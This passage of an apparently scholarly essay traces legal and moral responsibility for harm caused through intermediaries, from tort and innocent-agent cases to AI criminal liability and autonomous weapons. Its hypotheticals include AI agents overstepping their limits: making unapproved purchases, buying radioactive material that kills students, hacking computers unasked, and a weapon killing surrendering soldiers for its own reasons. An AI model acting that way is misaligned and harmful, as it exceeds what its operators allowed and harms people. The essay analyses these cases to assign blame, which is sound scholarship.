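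*Scott v Shepherd* (1773) tested the distinction. On the day of a fair in Somerset, Shepherd threw a lighted squib, a small firework, into a crowded market house. It landed on a gingerbread stall, and a man named Willis threw it across the market to save himself and the goods. It landed on a second stall, whose owner, Ryal, threw it on again. It then hit Scott in the face, exploded and put out one of his eyes. The jury awarded him £100, and Shepherd objected that Scott should not have sued in trespass.

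William Blackstone, who wrote the *Commentaries* on English law, agreed with Shepherd. He argued that the squib had come to rest on the first stall, and that Willis and Ryal were free agents who each gave it a new motion. His reasoning is close to Rav Pappa's ruling about the victim who drowns in water that reaches him by "second force". The other three judges decided for Scott. Chief Justice De Grey held that everything up to the explosion was a continuation of Shepherd's first act. He did not regard Willis and Ryal as free agents, because they had acted from "compulsive necessity" to protect themselves. Criminal lawyers reason in a similar way about innocent agents.

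Blackstone's account is more accurate as physics, since Shepherd's throw didn't carry the squib to Scott. But people will predictably try to get rid of a lighted firework thrown into a crowd, and that is a much better reason to hold the thrower responsible than the idea that his force was still in it. Blackstone thought Scott could probably have won with the other form of action, so the disagreement was about procedure. The distinction lost most of its importance when Parliament abolished the forms of action in the following century.

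### From directness to foresight

The idea of directness survived for a while in negligence law. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers carelessly dropped a plank into a ship's hold. The plank struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. The Court of Appeal made their employer pay for the whole loss because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness, even though nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire.

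The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the Commonwealth, rejected this rule in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). The crew of the ship Wagon Mound had carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Their manager stopped work to ask whether the oil could burn on water, was told it was safe, and let them carry on. About two days later, hot metal fell on cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned down. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could have foreseen the oil fouling the slipways but could not reasonably have known that it would catch fire. The Privy Council held that they did not have to pay for the fire. Its judges thought it unjust to make someone liable for any disaster that followed directly from a small act of carelessness.

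This brings the law much closer to the knowledge condition for blame. But whether a harm was foreseeable depends heavily on the evidence. The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire later sued, and in 1966 the Privy Council decided in their favour because, on the evidence in that case, the defendants' engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue in the first case that the fire was foreseeable. If it was, their own welders had been careless too, and under the local law of the time that could have defeated their whole claim.

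Other people's wrongdoing can also be foreseeable. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), seven boys from a borstal, a prison for young offenders, were camping on an island with three officers, who allegedly went to bed and left them unsupervised. The boys took a yacht to escape and damaged another moored nearby. The damaged yacht's owner sued the Home Office, which ran the borstals. The House of Lords held that, if the facts were as alleged, the Home Office could be liable even though the boys had chosen to take the yacht. Lord Reid said that another person's act would count as an intervening cause, ending the first person's responsibility, unless it was "very likely to happen". The boys were very likely to take a yacht because they needed a boat to escape from the island.

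This is a large change from the Talmud, where the sender of a fire could expect a competent carrier to refuse. The officers had no such excuse, because their job was to guard boys who were likely to do wrong. Bohlen and Burns had noticed in 1926 that American judges were starting to expect people to guard against crimes by others.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, published in 2010, combines these ideas in a single test. Under section 29, a person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. The *Restatement* gives the example of a hunter who hands his loaded shotgun to a friend's young daughter. If she drops it and it breaks her toe, the hunter isn't liable, because the danger that made his act careless was that she would shoot someone. Section 34 applies the same test when a force of nature or another person's independent act also contributes to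 the harm. The risk that borstal boys will steal a boat is what makes it careless to leave them unguarded on an island, so the theft doesn't relieve the officers of liability. Some liability doesn't depend on carelessness, as in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), but courts must still decide which harms it covers.

### When nobody could foresee the route

These tests are hard to apply when someone could foresee the kind of harm but not how it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in and knocked a lamp into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and one of the boys, aged eight, fell in and was badly burned. Nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still held the Post Office liable, because the boy's injuries were burns and a child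 could foreseeably be burned by a lamp.

A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an asbestos cement cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals at 800°C. A minute or two afterwards, the liquid erupted and burned a worker standing nearby. Nobody had known that heat would make the cover react this way. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable and would have burned him too, but it treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and awarded him no damages.

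It is hard to believe that both decisions are right. If "burns" describes the boy's injury precisely enough, it should do the same for the worker's. If the worker's employer had to foresee an eruption as distinct from a splash, then the Post Office had to foresee an explosion as distinct from a spilled lamp. The *Restatement (Third)* doesn't remove the problem, because its test still requires someone to decide how broadly to describe the risk, and it leaves that mostly to the jury's common sense.

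One way to choose the description is to ask what a careful person would have done, and why. A careful foreman would have left someone at the manhole to keep children from hurting themselves with the lamps, which would also have prevented the explosion. By this reasoning the worker has a fairly good claim too, because keeping the cover out of the vat would have prevented both the splash and the eruption. The best argument against him is that a splash is over in a moment, so once the cover had sunk without one, his employers had no reason to think anybody was still in danger.

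The same method helps with an intermediary that chooses its own means to a goal. In Shavit and colleagues' cheesecake example, the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user could hardly have predicted. Nobody would be responsible if responsibility required foreseeing the ticket, and everybody would be if it required only foreseeing that something might go wrong. But a careful deployer would make the agent ask before spending much money, because it might buy something the user doesn't want. The ticket is an unusual example of such a purchase, so its strangeness doesn't excuse a deployer who left out the approval step.

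## Poison given by an unknowing hand: criminal law and the innocent agent

A civil court can make someone pay for a harm because it was foreseeable. A murder conviction also requires a guilty mind, and the person with the guilty mind may have left the killing to someone who didn't know they were doing wrong.

In *R v Michael* (1840), Catherine Michael wanted her nine-month-old son George dead. According to LexPlug's *People v. Acosta*, a student summary filed under another case's name, she gave his nurse, Sarah Stephens, about an ounce of laudanum, a solution of opium. She said it was medicine and told Stephens to give George a teaspoonful every night. Stephens thought he didn't need medicine and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Another child found it and gave some to George, who died.

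Michael argued that the other child had caused the death. Legum's *R. v. Michael 173 ER 867* reports that the court replied that the child was an involuntary agent, so the law treated Michael as though she had given the poison herself.

Her plan had gone wrong, since the nurse never gave George the laudanum as she had asked, and the child who gave it to him knew nothing of her. But she meant George to die of that laudanum, and he did. Nobody who knew what was in the bottle made any decision between her handing it over and his death. The nurse chose to put it aside, but she thought it was medicine.

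The result might be different if the bottle had fallen off the mantelpiece and killed George. Michael would still have helped cause the death she wanted, but it would be odd to call it murder. Handing over the bottle was murderous because of the laudanum in it, which would have played no part in the death.

### The parts of the rule

Criminal lawyers call the child in this case an innocent agent. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a model statute from 1962, states the rule in section 2.06(2)(a), and New Jersey adopted it. Under Counsel Stack's *Liability for conduct of another; complicity* (2026), a person is accountable if, with the culpability the offence requires, he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". A prosecutor therefore has to prove three things:

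1. The defendant had the state of mind that the crime requires. Michael intended to kill.
2. Somebody else did the forbidden act but isn't guilty of the crime. Kentucky's version, in FindLaw's *Liability for conduct of innocent or irresponsible person*, covers people who lack legal capacity and people who don't know about the defendant's criminal purpose. The child who found the bottle was innocent on either ground, and the nurse would have been innocent on the second if she had given George his teaspoonful.
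3. The defendant caused that person to act. This is the weakest part of the case against Michael, because she never dealt with the child. The court evidently thought it enough that she had sent disguised poison into the place where George was being looked after.

German law reaches the same result in a short provision. Section 25(1) of the Criminal Code, as given in the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility*, makes anyone who commits an offence "himself or through another" liable as a principal. In both systems the defendant has committed the crime rather than merely helped with it. The difference matters because a helper's guilt normally depends on somebody else's, and in Michael's case nobody else was guilty.

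The Mishnah takes almost the reverse approach to a man who sends a fire with a deaf-mute. Because the carrier lacks legal capacity, the sender answers only to the judgment of Heaven.

### The adult who knows

If the nurse had recognised the laudanum and given it to George anyway, she would have been the murderer, and Michael would have been guilty as her accomplice. In *Causation in the Law*, H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré explain that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for the result, unless the two are acting together.

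The House of Lords applied this principle strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Marco Bosque had asked Simon Kennedy for "a bit to make him sleep". *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. Bosque injected himself and gave back the empty syringe. Kennedy left, and Bosque soon stopped breathing and died.

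A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The House of Lords had to decide when someone who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely injects himself and dies. The Lords answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never," as quoted in a later judgment published by the National Archives, and quashed the conviction.

Kennedy can't have been surprised that a man who asked for heroin injected it, and his own warning shows he had thought of the danger. If foresight were the test, he would have been at risk of conviction. In *Dorset Yacht*, Lord Reid thought the boys' theft didn't excuse the officers, precisely because it was so likely. But in a case like Kennedy's, a free and informed act protects the supplier from a manslaughter conviction however likely it was. Kennedy would have had no such protection if he had told Bosque that the syringe held a mild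 sedative, because Bosque would then have been as ignorant as the nurse.

The American criminal lawyer Sanford Kadish gave the best-known explanation in *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985). When someone drops a match in dry straw, the fire has to follow, given the straw and the air, but people don't think of decisions this way. We assume that a sane adult could have refused, however strong the temptation, so one person can give another reasons or help without causing what the other decides to do. On this view, a man who hires a killer hasn't caused the death, and the law of complicity exists to make him guilty through the killer's guilt.

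One objection to this explanation is that if nobody can cause a willed act, Michael should have gone free, because the child who picked up the bottle was also doing what he or she wanted. Kadish could reply that a child who doesn't know what poison is hasn't chosen to poison anyone. That is true, but it changes the test to whether the person understood the act and was mature enough to answer for it. Whether a will can be caused no longer matters much.

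German courts can hold a person responsible for committing a crime through someone else even when that intermediary is guilty too. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that members of East Germany's National Defence Council had killed people at the border through the guards who shot them, although the guards were also guilty. Kadish himself later asked why recklessly causing another person's crime should be different from recklessly causing any other harm.

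The rule is easier to defend as a matter of fairness. Bosque was entitled to risk his own life, and a nurse who knowingly poisons a baby can properly be punished as a murderer. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that plans cleverly doesn't break the link between a person and a crime unless it can also bear the guilt.

### When the user wants the crime

Criminal responsibility is easy to assign when a person uses a program to commit a crime. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) compares the program to a rock, which doesn't commit battery when someone uses it to hit a person. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) likewise treats a robot, however intelligent, as a tool for carrying out the programmer's intention.

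The American statutes refer to an innocent "person", which a program isn't, but the user is guilty whether or not the innocent-agent rule applies. If the program is just a tool, the user has committed the crime directly. Abbott and Sarch think the innocent-agent rule fits better if the program resembles a child.

The program's choice of method doesn't help the user either. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to empty her ex-husband's bank account and suggests guessing his password. The agent instead writes to the bank in his name, and a clerk sends the money. The clerk is an innocent agent in the ordinary sense. The woman wanted the money stolen and started the theft, so she has no better defence than Michael had when the poison reached her son by a route she hadn't planned.

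Liability is harder to assign when the program does a different kind of harm from the one its user intended. Abbott and Sarch imagine hackers who use an AI system to drain a fund of currency and, in doing so, unforeseeably shut down an electrical grid. The hackers are guilty of theft, but it is less clear whether they are also criminally liable for the shutdown. The law already punishes some unforeseen harms. In many American states, a burglar who startles a homeowner into a fatal heart attack can be guilty of murder, even if he thought the house was empty. Abbott and Sarch suggest a similar offence of "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI", which would not require a guilty mind about the further harm.

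But they also cite a theory that such offences are justified when the original crime typically carries a risk of the same general kind of harm, as burglary carries some risk of death. Stealing currency doesn't typically risk causing blackouts, so their example is a poor candidate for the new offence under that theory.

### When nobody wants it

In 2015 Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. The program had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities eventually returned everything except the Ecstasy, and a prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug was a reasonable way to start a public debate.

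The artists had little reason to be surprised, given where they had sent it to shop. So Abbott and Sarch invent a harder case, in which Harvard uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from online discussions of engineering projects, buys radioactive material on the dark web and has it sent to student housing, where it kills students. The programmers and the university took reasonable care and had lawful aims. The innocent-agent rule doesn't apply because, as Abbott and Sarch read it, it requires someone who intends the prohibited result or at least knows it will happen.

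The Model Penal Code is worded a little more broadly, since it requires only the culpability sufficient for the particular crime, which for manslaughter can be recklessness. This wouldn't matter much in practice, because a prosecutor who can prove that a user recklessly caused a death can charge the user directly, without the innocent-agent rule. Nobody in the Harvard case was reckless either.

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of liability that between them were supposed to cover the field.

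His first, perpetration via another, applies the innocent-agent rule, with the AI system in place of the child. It covers the case of the woman who robs her ex-husband.

The second is natural and probable consequences, which covers programmers and users who didn't plan the offence but should have foreseen it. Hallevy includes both people who were careless and people who planned one crime when the system committed another. Abbott and Sarch find the label odd, because the existing doctrine of that name applies to people who are already accomplices. A man who helps with a theft, for example, may also be guilty of a killing by the thief if it was foreseeable. A programmer with no criminal purpose isn't anyone's accomplice. Ordinary negligence law fits that programmer better, though it makes only some careless harms criminal.

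Under Hallevy's third model, direct liability, the AI system is itself guilty if it meets every element of an offence, external and internal. He argues that courts already convict corporations, which aren't human either, and that there is "no substantive legal difference" between corporations and AI systems. Only this model could produce a conviction in the Harvard case.

### Could the machine be guilty?

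Gless and colleagues reject direct liability for robots, at least as robots were in 2016. They rely partly on John Locke and Immanuel Kant, who thought a person can be held responsible because he is conscious of himself and regards his past acts as his own. German law builds on a similar idea. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice held that people deserve blame because they can choose right over wrong. German lawyers treat the principle that punishment requires blame as part of the constitution.

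Some German writers take a less demanding view, on which a conviction restores public trust in the law that the offender broke. Gless and colleagues answer that even on this view the offender must be able to take part in an argument about right and wrong, which is why courts don't convict small children. This is now their most dated point, because current AI agents can argue about right and wrong at length and sometimes refuse tasks on moral grounds. People can still dispute whether these agents understand what they are arguing about, but a court could no longer settle the matter by pointing out that a machine can't take part in the argument.

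Their objection about punishment has held up better. A robot owns nothing, so somebody else would have to pay its fine. Destroying it wouldn't affect it as death affects a person unless it wanted to go on existing, though it might look like an execution. They conclude that a robot can't connect what people do to it with what it did before.

Abbott and Sarch are more sympathetic to punishing AI systems. They point out that it could still deter the people who make and own the systems, and could publicly condemn what happened. They also think a court could build a workable idea of machine intent, much as courts did for corporations. They reject the proposal mostly for practical reasons. The law would have to make the system a legal person, and legal persons tend to acquire rights. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1933 about giving corporations too many rights, and American corporations have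 since won further protection for political spending and religious belief. Convicting a machine might also encourage people to think of it as human and trust it too much.

Convicting a program may also satisfy the public without punishing anyone who could have prevented the harm. Ordering a company to delete one version of a program it was about to replace anyway punishes nobody, and if the court makes the company pay instead, it might as well have tried the company.

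For cases like Harvard's, Abbott and Sarch would rather designate a "Responsible Person" for each system. Someone could register for the role, or the law could assign it by default to the manufacturer of a commercial product, and otherwise to the owner, the developer or the user, in that order. The Responsible Person would commit a crime by unreasonably failing to supervise the system. More boldly, they suggest that he could be guilty even without fault, particularly if the only penalty is a fine.

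The bolder version is hard to justify. Abbott and Sarch themselves say that strict criminal liability for designers "amounts to punishing the innocent". A person who registers has at least agreed to take the risk, but a user who gets the role only because nobody can trace the developer has not. Abbott and Sarch prefer civil liability in most of these cases, which seems right where the main need is to compensate the victims.

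### Guilt for letting it loose

That leaves the people who release an AI agent without wanting it to do harm. The Model Penal Code ranks guilty states of mind from purpose through knowledge and recklessness down to negligence. A person is reckless if they know of a substantial and unjustified risk and take it anyway, and negligent if they should have known of the risk but didn't.

Developers of learning systems can't predict everything the systems will do. Gless and colleagues describe how people might conclude from this either that nobody is negligent, because the machine acted by itself, or that the developer is always negligent, because anyone can foresee that an unpredictable machine may do harm. They reject the first conclusion with the example of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out and then pleads that tigers are uncontrollable, when that is the reason he had to keep it in.

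They also deny that the robot's decision breaks the chain between the developer and the harm. The machine's apparent choice may be the result of bad programming, and if the machine can't be guilty, excusing the people behind it would leave nobody to punish. The second reason is stronger if the free-act rule is based on fairness, because guilt would then pass to a later actor only if that actor could bear it, and a robot can't. Without that basis, it sounds like a complaint about an inconvenient result.

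The tiger example doesn't show how much care is enough, because there are many good reasons to release useful software and none to release a tiger in the street. Gless and colleagues therefore reject strict liability too. They would require developers to test a system thoroughly, watch how it learns, respond at once to reports of harm and withdraw it if they can't fix it. A developer who did all this would not be guilty if something still went wrong. They would allow less risk for a toy than for a machine with large social benefits.

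Gless and colleagues add that robots may one day become a normal risk of life, like falling trees. Under German law, a man who persuades his enemy to walk in a forest isn't guilty if a falling tree kills the enemy, even if he hoped it would. This comparison is less convincing because nobody profits from a falling tree, whereas machines become common because companies sell them. A company shouldn't be able to make a risk acceptable just by selling more machines. They avoid the worst of this problem by keeping developers liable for preventable errors.

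More recent writers largely accept that the guilty mind must be human. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that if liability depends on intention, people may escape it by using programs that have none. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, reply that legal intent has never been simply a matter of someone's actual mental state. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, so they can also treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to the people behind the system.

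This works well for contracts, where it is enough that someone deployed the system to make them. It works much less well in criminal law, because to convict someone is to declare publicly that they did something wrong. Gervais and Nay see the danger of sliding into strict liability, and for crime they favour targeted use of recklessness and endangerment offences. Endangerment offences punish people for creating a serious risk, whether or not harm follows. That fits the reasoning in *Ceballos*, where the judges refused to let a man's guilt depend on who happened to open his garage door.

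A law that punished only recklessness would reward companies for not testing their agents. A company that finds a dangerous fault in testing and releases the agent anyway is reckless, but one that never tests may truthfully say that it knew of no particular fault. There is therefore a good case for punishing gross negligence as well.

It can also be hard to find any one person in a company who was negligent enough to convict. *Mapping the Field* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) describes how Weigend has since considered extending corporate criminal responsibility to harm caused by AI devices. Slabe drafts an offence of this kind in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026). He argues that existing offences don't squarely fit when a company's AI agents break into somebody else's computers without being asked to. American hacking law, for example, requires intent.

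The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system, even if only for internal use. It wouldn't have to prove that any person, or the system, had a particular state of mind. The company would be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe bases the proposal on a British offence from 2023, under which a large organisation is guilty of failing to prevent fraud committed for its benefit unless it had reasonable fraud-prevention procedures.

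The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would instead treat a company's AI system like an employee, so that its acts count as the company's own. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt. A court would also have to infer a state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct, which could be hard to prove.

Slabe's offence comes closer to what the company might deserve blame for. It requires the company to prove that it took care, which is a serious step in a criminal trial because the company could be convicted when the evidence is evenly balanced. He justifies this because the company holds the evidence. The burden is easier to accept for a company than for an engineer who might go to prison. But the offence as drafted applies only to a defendant that both developed and deployed the system, so it would not cover a firm that bought another company's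 model and gave it dangerous powers.

The court would also have to decide which precautions were reasonable. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* lists the lack of well-defined standards of care among the major obstacles to convicting anyone of negligence over an AI system, and concludes in favour of regulation. If a regulator had already required spending limits and human approval for unusual purchases, a prosecutor in the Harvard case could simply ask whether the university had them in place.

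## The autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people: is anyone to blame?

Legislators can make a company pay for harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have mostly asked about blame, and their standard case comes from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI system bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The system knows what the soldiers are doing and kills them for a reason, not because it malfunctioned or misread its orders. Perhaps guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or perhaps it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it, and concludes that it wouldn't be fair to try anyone.

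### Losing control by degrees

Three years earlier, Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had made a more general argument about machines that learn. It has four premises.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control in this sense includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Nobody has enough control over a machine that keeps changing its own rules while it works.
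3. A human supervisor can't make up for this if the machine knows more than the supervisor or works too fast to follow.
4. Society can't do without such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same jobs.

The first three imply that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of what these machines do. The fourth implies that such cases will become more common.

Matthias illustrates the first premise with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, since everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, the manufacturer of a machine hands over control to the operator by explaining in the manual what to expect.

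To support the second premise, Matthias describes how programmers lost control in stages. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, so its makers can only test it from outside. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. He imagines a set of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower and strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a child.

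The argument's weak point is how much control is "enough". Matthias mentions a system for diagnosing lung cancer whose designers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. They couldn't predict any particular false alarm, but they did choose which kind of mistake the system would mostly make. In a footnote he dismisses statistics because, even if 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly, a given lift may still go wrong. That is true, but a buyer needs to know the failure rate to decide whether to take the risk.

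### Ruling out the suspects

Sparrow considers the possible culprits for the bombing one at a time. The programmers are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And the more the weapon learns from experience, the less its choices reflect the programmers' code. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

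The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if shells land off target, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow allows that this reasoning may cover a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails when a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence its actions without determining them.

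The machine itself is the remaining candidate for blame. Sparrow holds that only something that can be punished can be morally responsible, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind that would move us. If we punished a robot for something it hadn't done, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. Such a robot would be a moral person, and an army that lost one would have lost a soldier, which defeats the purpose of building it.

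Sparrow turns this gap into an objection to the weapon by adding a premise about just war, that someone must be able to take responsibility for each death. He regards this as the least respect that an army owes its enemies, and says that without it we treat them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but argues that it is wrong to use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to blame.

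Requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expects armies to drop the requirement because air combat is becoming too fast for humans to make the decisions and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI display to tell friend from foe.

The argument works only if the machine has enough of a will that its acts no longer belong to the officer, but not enough to be guilty itself. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who makes his own decisions but is too young to be responsible for them. This comparison seems to weaken his argument. If a ten-year-old with a rifle kills villagers, most people blame the adult who armed him and sent him there, and they blame that adult more because a child can't be trusted to hold back.

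### The officer who took the risk

The adult in that example knowingly took a terrible risk. Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a commander's control over risk is enough to meet the control condition. In his main case, which differs slightly from Sparrow's, a drone with orders to patrol an area and attack legitimate targets mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets.

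Under Himmelreich's strict test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not come about in any of them without that order. By this test the commander controls whether the drone goes out, with some chance of killing people. He doesn't control whether these particular soldiers die, because in a slightly different situation the drone would have attacked someone else, or nobody.

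To show that controlling whether somebody dies is enough for responsibility, Himmelreich imagines a killer who has two captives and a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which one dies, but if the machine kills the first, it would be absurd to excuse him on the grounds that it might have picked the second.

Unlike the commander, the killer wants a death. So Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue chief who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the danger, and both the climber and a ranger die. The chief wanted no one to die, but still has to answer for the decision to take the risk. Whether the chief also deserves blame depends on the evidence available at the time and the duties of the job.

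Himmelreich acknowledges that three plausible claims can't all be true: the commander doesn't control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the bombing. He gives up the third and holds that the commander is, strictly speaking, responsible for the risk. This will sound evasive to the dead soldiers' families. Anyone who agrees with them can say instead that control at the moment of launch is enough for responsibility, as Aristotle thought about a thrown stone. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because on both views the commander's blame depends on what he knew when he launched the drone.

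Sparrow's case is also best judged by what the officer knew. He would be reckless to send the weapon over a retreating army if trials had shown that it sometimes attacked people who were surrendering. If thousands of trials had shown no such attacks, he would be like a careful rescue chief. Himmelreich's argument doesn't distinguish between these situations, because it deals with control and sets the knowledge condition aside.

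International criminal law holds a commander responsible for crimes by troops if the commander had effective control of them, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits machines badly, since a machine commits no crime and can't be punished, but its test of knowledge is still useful. After the first massacre, any officer who launches the same weapon unchanged has reason to know what it may do.

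### Blame as a practice

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap because moral responsibility is a flexible process that can adapt to new kinds of technology. This view is quite plausible, since people hold companies and teenagers responsible without first settling what control is. They demand explanations, apologies and changes, and adjust these demands to whoever they are dealing with. After the bombing, investigators could question the officer and the engineers, and the army could withdraw the weapon or retrain it.

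But people can find someone to blame without finding the right person. An inquiry might blame the lieutenant who happened to be watching the screen, which would be another case of the moral crumple zone. Sparrow expects something like this, which is why he thinks automatically blaming the commander would be unjust. To explain why scapegoating the lieutenant is wrong, Tigard would need a standard of fairness, and the obvious one is based on what the lieutenant knew and could control.

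*Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) connects this dispute to an older one about whether being responsible or being held responsible comes first. If people are responsible before anyone reacts to them, a gap is possible, because the reaction may fit nobody. If being responsible just means being held responsible under our practices, we can close the gap by changing those practices. Oimann and Tollon conclude that the problem comes from how we think about responsibility, not from the machines. The chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI does not necessarily lead to a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

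Some military writers also doubt that the responsibility gap is a serious problem. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, points out that soldiers' decisions under stress have always been opaque. An AI system can at least record what information it used and which options it rejected, and investigators can use that record to hold the commander to account. For DKI APCSS, the ethical problem is that the weapons may not be predictable enough.

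The point about records is a good one, because a drone can store everything it detects, while a frightened soldier often can't reconstruct what he saw. But a list of rejected options doesn't explain why a neural network rejected them. Predictability also affects responsibility, since a commander who can't predict roughly what a weapon will do has a better excuse for what it did, and also a better reason not to launch it.

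### Answering without being at fault

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept Sparrow's view that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do.

A general who signed an agreement to accept blame in advance could promise to resign or apologise, but it is much harder to see how his signature could make him guilty of a massacre that he neither wanted nor could have foreseen. Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher in Hamburg, rejected the proposal in 2022 because it treated blame as something a person can take on beforehand. He thought people could voluntarily make themselves *answerable*, even after the harm had happened, so that others could demand an explanation from them.

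In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener now argues that many people are answerable whether they volunteer or not. He starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and called it bad luck, the parents would be right to be appalled. The driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though it may be enough to say that he did his best and failed. Kiener proposes that anyone who caused a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that type is answerable for it, even if they were not at fault.

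He defends this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A father who should have taken his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. In the same way, the driver's duty to prevent accidents becomes a duty to answer for the one he couldn't prevent.

If the lorry drives itself, the software engineers, the testers, the compliance officers, the designers of the display and the user may all have contributed to the accident, and all had duties to guard against it. So Kiener thinks the real difficulty is that so many people are responsible, which is again the problem of many hands.

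This gives Sparrow much of what he wants for the soldiers' relatives. They can ask the officer why he sent the weapon, and he has to reply. But he can't tell them why it killed men who were surrendering, because he didn't decide that, and there is nobody else to ask. A general whose troops had massacred prisoners might be equally unable to explain the killings, but the relatives could then ask the troops.

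Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) would say that one kind of responsibility can be missing while others are present. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* they distinguish gaps in culpability, in moral accountability to the people affected, in public accountability for what officials do, and in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm. They criticise fatalists, who think nothing can be done, and people who expect a single technical or legal fix. Their remedy is "meaningful human control", which means designing the machines along with the human roles and institutions around them, so that the whole system responds to the relevant human reasons.

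This division is helpful in the case of the weapon. Good records would help the officer explain himself to the relatives, a parliamentary inquiry could deal with the ministers who bought the weapon, and training could make engineers aware of their duties before anyone is hurt. But if everyone had been careful, none of these measures would make anyone culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right that people want more than a culprit after an atrocity, but Sparrow's argument depends mainly on culpability.

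### Living with the gap

It may not matter very much if no one is to blame. The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that people who worry about responsibility gaps haven't shown why the gaps are so bad. He tried to answer the two main worries, that gaps will have harmful consequences and that they violate the rules of just war.

Suppose an army can fight a war with human units, which will commit ten massacres with someone to blame for each, or with autonomous weapons, which will commit one massacre for which nobody is to blame. Sparrow's premise seems to favour the human units. But it would be very hard to justify the nine extra massacres to their victims on the grounds that someone could be put on trial.

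However, the example assumes that the army will be just as careful when nobody can be blamed. If officers choose the weapons to make prosecution unlikely, there may be more massacres than expected from the tests. An army could reduce this danger by dismissing officers whose units do badly and compensating victims from its own budget, neither of which requires proof of guilt. So Königs's position is plausible, provided the other forms of responsibility remain in force.

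Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody, and the people who make them can carry the burden for life. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. A machine could make the choice instead, but this relieves the doctor only if we accept that nobody is to blame for the result.

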